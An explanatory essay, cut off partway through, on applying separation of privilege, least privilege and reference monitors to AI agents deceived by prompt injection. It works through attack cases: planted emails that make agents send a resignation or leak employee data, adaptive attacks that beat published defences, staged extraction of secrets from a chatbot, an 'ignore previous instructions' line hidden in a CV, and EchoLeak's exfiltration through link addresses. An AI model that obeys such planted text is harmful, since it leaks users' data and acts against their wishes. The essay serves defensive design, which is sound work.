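# Designing systems so that no single deceived component can cause serious harm

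## What the principle says and where it comes from

Security engineers often assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive any one part of a system, whether a program, a person or a language model, and they arrange the other parts so that the deception does little harm. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the rule down for computers in 1975. Engineers have since built it into operating systems, web browsers and payment systems, and are now applying it to AI agents, which an attacker can mislead through an email or a web page.

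A bank can limit the loss from a deceived clerk without making the clerk harder to fool. A clerk who accepts a forged letter, or mistakes a caller for the branch manager, can pay out only what is in the clerk's own drawer. Opening the vault requires a second key, held by another employee who has not seen the letter.

A component is any part of a system that takes in information and acts on it, whether a program, a service, a model or a person. Its authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through other components. For example, the authority of a clerk with a cash drawer covers the drawer and anything a colleague will do because the clerk asked. A component's worst-case harm is the largest loss that could result if an attacker made all of the component's choices.

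### Deceived, compromised and faulty components

A faulty component goes wrong by accident, through a bug, a worn disk or a tired worker's miscount. A compromised component is under the attacker's control, as when an intruder has replaced a program's code or bribed a clerk. A deceived component works as its builders intended but acts for the attacker because the attacker gave it false information, as with a clerk who accepts a forged letter and may have followed every step of the procedure.

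Early computer designers planned mostly for faults. Anderson complained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report to the US Air Force, that they had considered only a benign environment, so the existing controls were meant to contain accidents and errors. Such controls work poorly against an attacker. A flaw that careless users would trigger once in a million sessions is nearly harmless until someone learns where it is and can trigger it every time. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise noted that a designer can make it very unlikely that anyone will bypass a safeguard by accident, yet the safeguard will still offer little protection against someone who bypasses it on purpose.

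Deception and compromise are more alike. A compromised program can do anything its authority allows, including things its code never did before, while a deceived component does only what an attacker can persuade it to do. That is a smaller set of actions, but nobody can say exactly how much smaller, so it is safer to estimate the worst-case harm as if the two were the same. They do differ in how they can be repaired. Administrators can reinstall a compromised program and programmers can fix a faulty one, but a deceived component has no broken part to replace. If it is restarted and receives the same message, it may well do the same thing again.

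A bank can train its clerks to spot forgeries, so that deception succeeds less often, and put a second lock on the vault, so that the bank loses less when deception does succeed. If an attacker makes *n* attempts, each succeeds with probability *p*, and each success causes a loss of *L*, the expected loss is *n* × *p* × *L*. Training lowers *p* and the second lock lowers *L*.

Relying on a low *p* is risky because the attacker chooses *n*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A component that withstands 99 attempts in 100 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the first hundred attempts, and a better than 99% chance in the first five hundred. Any estimate of *p* also comes from attacks that people have already tried, and the next attacker may use a new one. A limit on *L* still holds when attackers improve, provided that they cannot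 also deceive whatever enforces it. The limit must cover the total loss from repeated attacks, because a thief who can take $50 any number of times can take far more than $50.

Training is still useful because lowering *p* lowers the expected loss. But it doesn't determine how much harm a single successful deception can cause, which the 1975 rule addresses.

### The 1975 principles

Saltzer had worked on Multics, an early system that let many people use one computer at once and whose builders took unusual care over security. According to Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer listed five design principles from Multics in 1974. The next year, he and Schroeder expanded the list into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight principles.

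The principle that bears most directly on deception is separation of privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham, a British computer scientist, with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than one that needs a single key, because its owner can keep the keys apart and make different people, organisations or programs responsible for them. Once the keys are separated, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects. These three cases correspond quite closely to a component that is faulty, one that is deceived and one that has started working for the attacker. The two-key lock protects against all three because each compromises only one key.

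Their two examples come from outside computing. A bank's safe-deposit box opens with two keys, normally one held by the bank and the other by the customer. A swindler who tricks the customer into handing over a key still needs the bank's key, and a dishonest employee cannot open the box alone. Similarly, a nuclear weapon fires only if two different people both give the correct command. Smith adds that the crew of the American Titan II missile kept the launch codes in a safe with two separate padlocks, so that neither member of the two-person team could launch alone. In a computer, the two keys can be any two conditions that a program must meet before it gets access.

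The principle protects a system only to the extent that its components are separate. If two keyholders read the same forged letter and both believe it, they provide no more protection than one would. This problem comes up constantly in practice with two-person rules.

For most actions, a less burdensome safeguard than requiring two signatures is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the authority the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined an airline whose reservation agents can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names they can supply, while only the boarding agent can also print the list of everyone on a flight. The airline might do this so that police requests for a passenger list go to a manager at the right level. It also means that an impostor who phones the reservation desk posing as a detective can't get the list, even if the agent believes him,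 because the agent can't print it.

Three more of the eight principles concern how a system enforces such limits. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object against the rules, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. To do this, the system must be able to identify reliably who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also skeptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed since then. Smith gives the example of a file whose permissions change after a program has opened it.

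Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses any action that nobody has expressly allowed. The argument for this is that people are more likely to notice a designer's mistakes. If the designer forgets an entry in a list of permitted actions, a legitimate user will soon be refused and complain. But if the system instead relies on a list of forbidden actions, a forgotten entry means it allows something it should not, and nobody has any reason to find out in ordinary use.

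Economy of mechanism means keeping a system's design small and simple. Normal use does not exercise improper routes into the system, so it will not reveal them. Someone has to look for them by inspecting the code line by line, which is feasible only if the code is short.

The remaining three principles are open design, least common mechanism and psychological acceptability, which deal with secrecy, shared machinery and ease of use respectively. Saltzer and Schroeder saw all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute laws, and thought a design that broke one deserved a careful second look.

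### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Three years before the tutorial, Anderson had described the mechanism that does the checking. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be able to write and run their own programs. Anderson's panel assumed that one of these people might be hostile. It proposed a reference monitor, which stands between users or programs and the objects they act on, such as files, devices and other programs. The monitor checks each request against a list of what that user or program may do. The list is like a grid with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. An entry might permit reading a file but not changing it.

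Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the first two requirements.

The report then applied them to a commercial machine of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But the program had to call on the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

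A related idea is the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined it for an operating system as the totality of its access control mechanisms. If designers have drawn the boundary properly, the guarantee holds even when a component outside the base breaks, gives false information or is deceived. A failure inside the base can break the guarantee, so designers have to get every component they add to it right.

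A reference monitor can check who is asking and for what, but not why, which limits its protection against deception. If an attacker misleads a program into asking to delete a file that it has permission to delete, the monitor finds the matching entry in the grid and allows the request. (Norm Hardy later used the name "confused deputy" for a component that an attacker tricks into misusing its own authority.) The monitor does guarantee that the deceived program stays within its own row of the grid. How much harm the program can do within that row depends on how closely whoever filled in the entries followed least privilege.

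### From the Orange Book to zero trust

Most of the 1975 principles passed into the US Defense Department's standard for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book and first published in 1983. Later stages include Hardy's confused deputy in 1988 and the division of the OpenSSH login program in 2002 and the Chromium web browser in 2008 into more and less powerful parts. They also include a movement in network security that began with the Defense Department's "black core" work and the Jericho Forum in 2004. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named this movement "zero trust", and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its account of the approach in 2020.

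Companies traditionally secured their networks at the edge, with a firewall between them and the internet, and gave anyone logged in on the inside access to a broad range of machines. An attacker who got past the firewall, or tricked an employee into opening the wrong attachment, could then move from machine to machine with little to stop them. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) starts from the opposite assumption, that an attacker is already present and the company's own network deserves no more trust than any other. Access to one resource does not grant access to another, and each request goes through a decision point, which evaluates who is asking, from what device and under what circumstances, and an enforcement point, which opens or refuses the connection.

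Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain the aim. Everyone passes through one security checkpoint and can then move freely near the gates, where the airport treats them all as equally safe. A zero-trust design puts a checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting, to shrink the area of free movement.

Smith judged in 2012 that complete mediation and economy of mechanism had both dropped out of mainstream practice. Software companies sell new features, so there was no market for simplicity. Checking had been split among firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, none of which had enough information to decide a case alone. Putting an enforcement point in front of each resource restores a looser form of complete mediation, though Rose and colleagues accept that the system may have evaluated a requester "sometime recently" rather than at the moment of the request. Saltzer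 and Schroeder distrusted that kind of shortcut.

Zero trust has the same weakness as the reference monitor. A deceived employee who logs in properly from a well-maintained laptop and asks for something the job permits will usually get it. But zero trust makes it harder for the damage to spread from there.

### Agents and prompt injection

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service, and lets it call them repeatedly until it has finished a task. The software around the model runs each call, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts it for the next step. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, uses "agent" for any language-model system that uses tools.

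Prompt injection is text that someone places where a model will read it, in order to make the model do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes it as a form of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away, and specifies that the text comes from a third party. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, also applies the term to users who talk a chatbot out of its own rules. The third-party sense is the relevant one for deceived components, because in that case the user is honest and the model is running as built, but the instruction comes from a stranger.

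The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an attack that OpenAI found by setting an automated attacker on its own browser agent. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office message, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation instead. After a security update, the agent caught the attempt and asked the user what to do. The update made that deception rarer, but requiring the user's approval before any email is sent would have limited the harm whatever the agent had read.

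Researchers have found that much of the vocabulary of the 1970s fits agents well. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats every credible defence at the level of actions as a reference monitor at the tool boundary, the point where the model's requests become real calls. Anderson's requirements then serve as a checklist. Mediation is incomplete if an agent can act by a route the monitor does not cover, and people will struggle to verify the monitor's policy if a language model writes it. On the same grounds, the paper favours a small, deterministic policy engine over a second model as judge. The two principles that Smith had seen fade are therefore back in demand. They may suit agents better than they suited office networks, because where designers have made tool calls the only way for a model to act, a single checker can inspect every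 action it requests.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise has a monitor validate every request from the untrusted part of the system, and sorts known attacks by the principles they violated. It lists a prompt injection against ChatGPT Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, as a failure of information flow and of human safeguards, but not of least privilege or complete mediation. This is consistent with the fact that a monitor can check every request and still approve one that resulted from an attacker's instructions.

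Least privilege is harder to carry over to agents. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. Some of that is carelessness, but it is also hard to specify an agent's needs in advance. An ordinary program has a fixed purpose, so someone can list beforehand what it requires. A language model can stand in for almost any program, and what it needs depends on what its user has just asked for.

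### The customer-service comparison

OpenAI reached the old rule by way of fraud prevention. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks had come to look less like crude commands and more like confidence tricks. One example, reported by outside researchers in 2025, was an email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among ordinary chores, it included a claim that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and should submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing it worked half the time, though that figure applies only to this email and one user request, a broad instruction to research the day's messages. The example shows that such an attack can look much like ordinary work email. A filter that tries to catch it has to detect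 a lie, often without the context that would reveal it.

OpenAI compared an agent to a customer-service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The worker wants to serve the employer but spends the day talking to strangers, some of whom will say that a refund never arrived, or make threats. The company gives the worker rules but expects that some customers will still mislead the worker. So it also uses deterministic systems, which apply fixed rules whatever a customer says, to limit the refunds a worker can give and to flag suspicious emails. OpenAI advises anyone who builds a model into a product to ask what controls a human in that position should have, and to install them.

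The company combines this with a method for deciding where to put controls. An attacker needs a source (a place to influence the system, such as a web page) and a sink (an action that becomes harmful under that influence, such as sending data to an outside address). OpenAI says that most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT try to connect the two by getting the assistant to pass private information from a conversation to an outsider, and that the model's training leads it to refuse in most cases. For attacks the model doesn't refuse, OpenAI built a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation in outgoing data. If it finds any, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way.

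OpenAI used an earlier form of this comparison in December 2025, when it wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder called the comparison misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust and time pressure, which people can learn to resist, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical defect that the developer is responsible for fixing. It argued that likening the two shifts responsibility onto users. The Decoder is largely right about the cause, but a refund limit works the same way however the worker was deceived. The complaint about responsibility is stronger against controls that ask the user to decide, as Safe Url sometimes does, because a user may approve a request without understanding it.

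The Schneier on Security essay points to a different weakness in the analogy. It describes current models as far more gullible than people and says they lack the reflex that makes a drive-through worker stop and say, "let me ask my boss". This strengthens the case for outside limits but also casts doubt on OpenAI's advice about where to set them. Employers set controls on the assumption that an employee's own judgement will stop most frauds first. A refund cap that suits a worker whom customers fool twice a year may be far too high for a model that holds thousands of conversations at once, any number of which may contain the same deceptive message.

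## Why a language model has to be assumed deceivable

If developers could stop prompt injection altogether, nobody would need refund caps or second keys to guard against it. It is reasonable to hope they can, because web programmers once solved a problem that looked much the same.

### The cure for SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose a shop's website asks for the customer's name and inserts the entry into the command "find the orders where the name is '…'". Typing Smith returns Smith's orders. But if a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest of the entry becomes part of the command. The database now looks for orders where the name is blank or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns everybody's orders.

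A parameterised query prevents this without anyone having to recognise the entry as an attack. The program first sends the command with an empty slot for the name. It sends the name only after the database has interpreted the command, so the name can't change what the command does. The database can only compare the entry with the names in its table. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none.

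David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that prompt injection probably won't become rare the way SQL injection did, and warns that many security professionals expect it to. According to the post, SQL injection first appeared nearly 30 years ago and peaked around 2010. A decade of break-ins then led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites.

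### One stream of tokens

A language model processes commands and data together, rather than fixing the command before the data arrives. The software around the model joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of any email or web page into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give their own part more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that can fail on inputs unlike the model's training data.

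David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This text may change the score because the model receives it as more tokens in its input, whereas in a parameterised query it would be as harmless as an odd customer name.

Developers can make such attacks succeed less often, for instance by wrapping outside text in tags that mark it as data. David C recommends measures like this but is warier of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a message endlessly. Buyers should also distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

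Security engineers know how to fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", one that nobody can fully fix. He concludes that designers should assume an injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

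This argument rests on how current models work, so it leaves open the possibility that someone could build a model with an enforced boundary. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper cure.

Even an enforced boundary would be awkward to use, because agents have to follow some of the instructions they find. A shop's database never needs to run a customer's name as a command, but a user who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide. The agent may also need to follow a tool's documentation on the order of calls, or an error message on how to correct a failed request. A rule against acting on anything in outside text would stop the attacks, but also much of the useful work. The agent therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker can write one that seems to.

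### Twelve published defences

Researchers measure attacks by their success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. A common test is AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent routine jobs in simulated software, such as an email account, a chat workspace and a bank, and plants an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads while doing them. The test records whether the agent finished the user's job and whether it followed the attacker's instructions.

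AgentDojo comes with a set of ready-made attacks, so a defence can score well by stopping those and little else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

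The team's automated attackers worked in a loop. They proposed messages, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the scores to write better ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. Two of the twelve defences dealt mainly with jailbreaks, in which the user is the one seeking forbidden content. The results for prompt injection were just as bad:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
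|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | Above 95% (about 1% with ready-made attacks) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% (about 1% with ready-made attacks) |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% (2% with ready-made attacks) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a second model to filter out attacks | Above 90% |
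| PIGuard | Uses a second model to filter out attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

One message that got past Prompt Sandwiching looked like a notice from the chat software. It said that posting to outside channels required a one-time validation, whose first step was to invite a stranger to the workspace. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the message presented the attack as a way to fulfill it. A message that got past the Protect AI filter claimed that company policy required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain tracking file. Neither message looks much like an attack to a reader who doesn't know the company's real policies. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

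The attack on MELON shows how knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the material rather than the user's request must have caused them, so MELON raises an alarm. The attackers added a note telling any system summarising the text to disregard the instructions above, so that the two runs would differ and MELON would raise no alarm.

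Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including large computing budgets and, for those facing filters, the filter's confidence score after each try, which an outsider often could not see. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now old. The team also used different tests for different defences, so its figures can't be used to rank them. But the results do show that when few attacks from a fixed list succeed, that is very weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can keep trying. On a subset of cases that both people and software attempted, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded on every case.

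### Nine configurations and a patient attacker

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested how long defences last. The team put three secrets, including an access token and a database ID, in a chatbot's instructions and had a second model try to extract them. The attacker was the user rather than a third party, but most of the defences were of the same general kinds. The team ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, one of which had no defence. In each round, the attacking model sent ten messages, then kept the five most successful and rewrote them for the next round, for up to 500 rounds.

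Five defences that relied on a model to spot or resist attacks eventually leaked all or nearly all of what they were protecting. A filter on the user's messages lasted until round 39, written rules against revealing credentials until round 49, and tags around the user's text until round 84. Telling the model that its developer's instructions outranked the user's worked until round 247, and stating the security rules at both the start and end of the prompt worked until round 277. Each time, the attacker got almost nothing for many rounds and then nearly everything in one. A 25-round test would have found only small or partial leaks in all five.

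In one successful attack, a model asked a chatbot to write a script that compares configurations, with the chatbot's full instructions stored in a variable. The chatbot revealed a fragment of its instructions but no secrets. The attacking model then changed the request to a script that checks whether redaction had worked. The chatbot now had a reason to include the real secrets, and it included them.

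When the team combined the model-based defences, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and none of those leaks scored high enough to contain a secret. Several weak defences together worked much better than any one of them. The abstract's conclusion that every defence relying on the model to protect itself "eventually broke" is therefore harsher than the data support.

The paper's preferred defence did better still, letting nothing through. It is a short piece of ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text copied from the instructions. But the scoring also looked for copied text, so neither the filter nor the scoring would have detected a reply that spelled a secret backwards. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for verifying such controls.

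### What repetition does to a small percentage

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a success rate for single attempts can make a model look safer than it is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's results for the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the attacker succeeded in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%.

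If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, the attacker would succeed within ten attempts 38% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and within a hundred attempts 99% of the time. The 38% is close to the measured figure, but the 99% is much too high.

The likely reason is that some cases are harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63% of the cases and no chance in the other 37%. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. After ten attempts the attacker has succeeded in 34% of all cases, and after a hundred in 63%, because almost all the vulnerable cases have been broken by then. These figures match Gray Swan's almost exactly.

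If case *i* falls with probability *pᵢ* at each attempt, the share that has fallen after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ over all the cases. When the cases differ in difficulty, this share is lower than it would be if every case had the average probability.

Other mixtures would fit the three numbers about as well. The 37% might include cases where one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, which a test of a hundred attempts would rarely reveal. The calculation also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure, but the attackers in the two studies above learned from every attempt.

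Because attacks are harder in some cases than in others, some uses of a model may be quite safe, but a designer can't tell from the average success rate which ones, and an attacker who finds an easy case can keep returning to it. However unevenly the successes fall, the number an attacker can expect is still the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate. If a thousand people's agents read the restructuring email that OpenAI published, under the conditions in which it worked half the time, about five hundred of those agents would be deceived.

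### How far newer models have improved

Developers have since trained their models much harder against injection. In 2026 Gray Swan's tests moved to a newer set of attacks. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, explains that Anthropic dropped the older benchmark because its Claude models had nearly reached the top score. Anthropic's version of the new one has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

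| Model | Set of attacks | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 1,130 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (mid-2026) | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | 1,810 | not given | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 1,810 | not given | 8.5% |

The table doesn't show that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra, because the companies used different sets of attacks. But each company cut its own rate to about a third within months.

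OpenAI's internal figures improved even more. Indirect attacks, which arrive in third-party content, succeeded against its models 3.77% of the time before Astra and 0.21% with it. OpenAI measured this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used to train the model, so the result is weaker evidence than a good score against unfamiliar attackers would be. Attacks in Gray Swan's contest did succeed more often, though the two tests count success differently.

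Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on.

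Those safeguards made a far bigger difference to a later browser agent. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without the safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that connects the same model to its own browser without equivalent safeguards may see a rate closer to 31.5%. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate without safeguards in that comparison, 5.9%. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that a single attempt against Mythos Preview succeeded only 0.1% of the time on Gray Swan's older benchmark.

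The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent, running Opus 5, failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a large change from 2025, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that the true rate is zero. If an attack had a 2.3% chance of succeeding in each scenario, there would be a 5% chance of no successes in 129. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a success, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

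New tests also tend to find new weaknesses. The security company PromptArmor built its *FrontierBreach* benchmark around long office jobs, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but if its claim is right, a designer who had relied on the other benchmarks would have concluded that the model was immune.

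### Whether better models will make the assumption unnecessary

Models have become harder to deceive, which raises the question of whether designers will soon be able to stop planning for deception. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human can, but adds that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

That qualification matters because many products don't use the most robust model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI added to its line after Astra, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. Sol failed nearly fourteen times as often as Astra, though both belong to the same generation.

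A more capable model does not always resist prompt injection better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates on indirect attacks of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol failed most often, though it was the strongest of the three on OpenAI's medical benchmarks. The differences are small, but they suggest that much of the recent progress comes from training against injection rather than from general capability.

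Even if models come to resist deception better than humans do, as OpenAI expects, that would not be enough to justify trusting one alone. Banks and missile crews use two keys because a single keyholder can be compromised. No bank would give even its most sceptical employee sole access to the vault, and a model that is equally hard to deceive should not have it either.

How rare deception must become before a designer can ignore it depends on the worst harm it could cause. Consider an agent that reads a million messages a year, of which one in a thousand is an attack. If 0.2% of attacks succeed, the agent will be deceived about twice a year. If the most an attacker can get is a $50 refund, the company can accept that and put its effort elsewhere. If the agent can empty the payroll account, even one deception in ten years is too many. People who expect better models to solve the problem may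 therefore already be right about low-stakes work.

Relying on a model to resist deception is harder to justify when its actions could cause serious harm, because nobody can measure a very low failure rate against attacks that haven't been invented yet. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is secure. A parameterised query doesn't depend on such a test, since its safety follows from how the database handles the command. As models improve, companies also tend to trust them with more, so each deception can do more damage even as deceptions become rarer.

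### Where the comparison with scams misleads

The Decoder objected to comparing prompt injection with scams because scams exploit human psychology, while injection exploits a technical defect. The attacks that beat the twelve defences included both kinds.

StruQ trains a model to keep instructions apart from data. Most of the attacks that succeeded against it imitated the developer's own instructions, and they worked because the model cannot reliably tell who wrote which part of its input. The Decoder is right about attacks of this sort, since an office worker almost never has this problem. However official a letter looks, its reader knows that it came in the post and is not their own thought.

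The false policy about deleting a tracking file, by contrast, would probably fool a new employee too, because the only way to recognize it as false is to know, or find out, that the company has no such policy.

People are also more likely than models to notice repeated attempts to deceive them. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, the attacker sent more than 2,700 messages before the most durable of the five defences failed. A clerk who received that many requests for a password, each with a new excuse, would have called security early on. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of earlier attempts, so the surrounding system has to track them. David C advises developers to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed and the early failures may reveal the attack.

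An attack most resembles a scam when it contains no instruction. Suppose a company tells its agent to pay suppliers' invoices, and the agent receives an email stating that a supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would correctly treat the email as data, but might still send the money to a thief, because nothing in the email reveals whether the account number is genuine. The agent would have to phone the supplier to find out, just as an accounts clerk would.

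## Listing what each component reads and what it can do

An accounts agent that accepts new bank details by email reads messages from strangers and can move the company's money. A reviewer can spot that combination without predicting what a thief will write, by listing what the agent reads next to what it can do. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT when it looks for sources that an attacker could connect to sinks. For a system with several components, the work takes five steps:

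1. Draw every component, including the people, with an arrow from A to B wherever B acts on what A produces.
2. Beside each component, list every source it reads that an outsider can write to.
3. List every sink it can reach with its own tools and permissions.
4. Follow the arrows, and add the sinks of every component that will act on its output.
5. Write down the worst-case harm, as a sum of money, a number of records or a description of what would stop working.

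Tracing where each component's output goes is the easiest step to skip. Suppose the company splits the accounts job between a mail agent and an ordinary program. The agent reads invoices and adds them to a payment list, and every Friday the program pays every invoice on the list that is under $10,000. The agent has no access to the bank, so a list of its own permissions makes it look harmless. But an attacker who deceives it into adding a hundred invoices of $9,999 each can take nearly $1 million, because the program will pay them all.

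Exposure also passes along the arrows in the drawing. The payment program never opens an email, but it acts on account numbers that a stranger supplied. A component's authority therefore includes the sinks of everything downstream of it, and its exposure includes whatever outsiders can write to anything upstream. The designer has to cut, guard or knowingly accept each path from a source to a sink.

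To estimate the worst-case harm, David C's post suggests assuming that the attacker controls the tools directly, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess what an attacker could persuade the model to do. The same post cites a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For a mail agent that can add invoices to the payment list, a reviewer can ask whether the company would let anyone who can email it do the same. If not, the agent has more authority than is safe for something that reads the company's email.

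The yardstick also works when nobody can say in advance what will go wrong. In spring 2026, attackers used an AI-assisted tool for recovering Instagram accounts to reset other people's passwords and take over their accounts. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported that up to 20,225 people were affected, though SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* explains that the true number may be smaller, because some of those accounts may have been opened only by their owners. *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026) reports Meta's position that the tool "functioned as intended" and a bug was to blame. If so, the tool was not deceived in the sense used here. But an account-recovery tool has to deal with people who can't log in, so a reviewer could have written "gives a stranger someone else's account" beside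 it without knowing which flaw would cause that.

### EchoLeak from source to sink

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on it that researchers at Aim Security developed in January 2025 and reported privately to Microsoft. The attacker has no account at the victim's company and can only send an employee an email.

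A quick review would find a source but no sink. Copilot read email from outsiders alongside confidential files, but it couldn't send email. It only wrote an answer on the employee's screen.

The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request to compile confidential project files for compliance reasons. It added that the reply should not mention the email. This wording got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put confidential information into the web address of a link in its answer. Whoever runs a website can see every address visitors request from it, so opening the link would send the information to the attacker.

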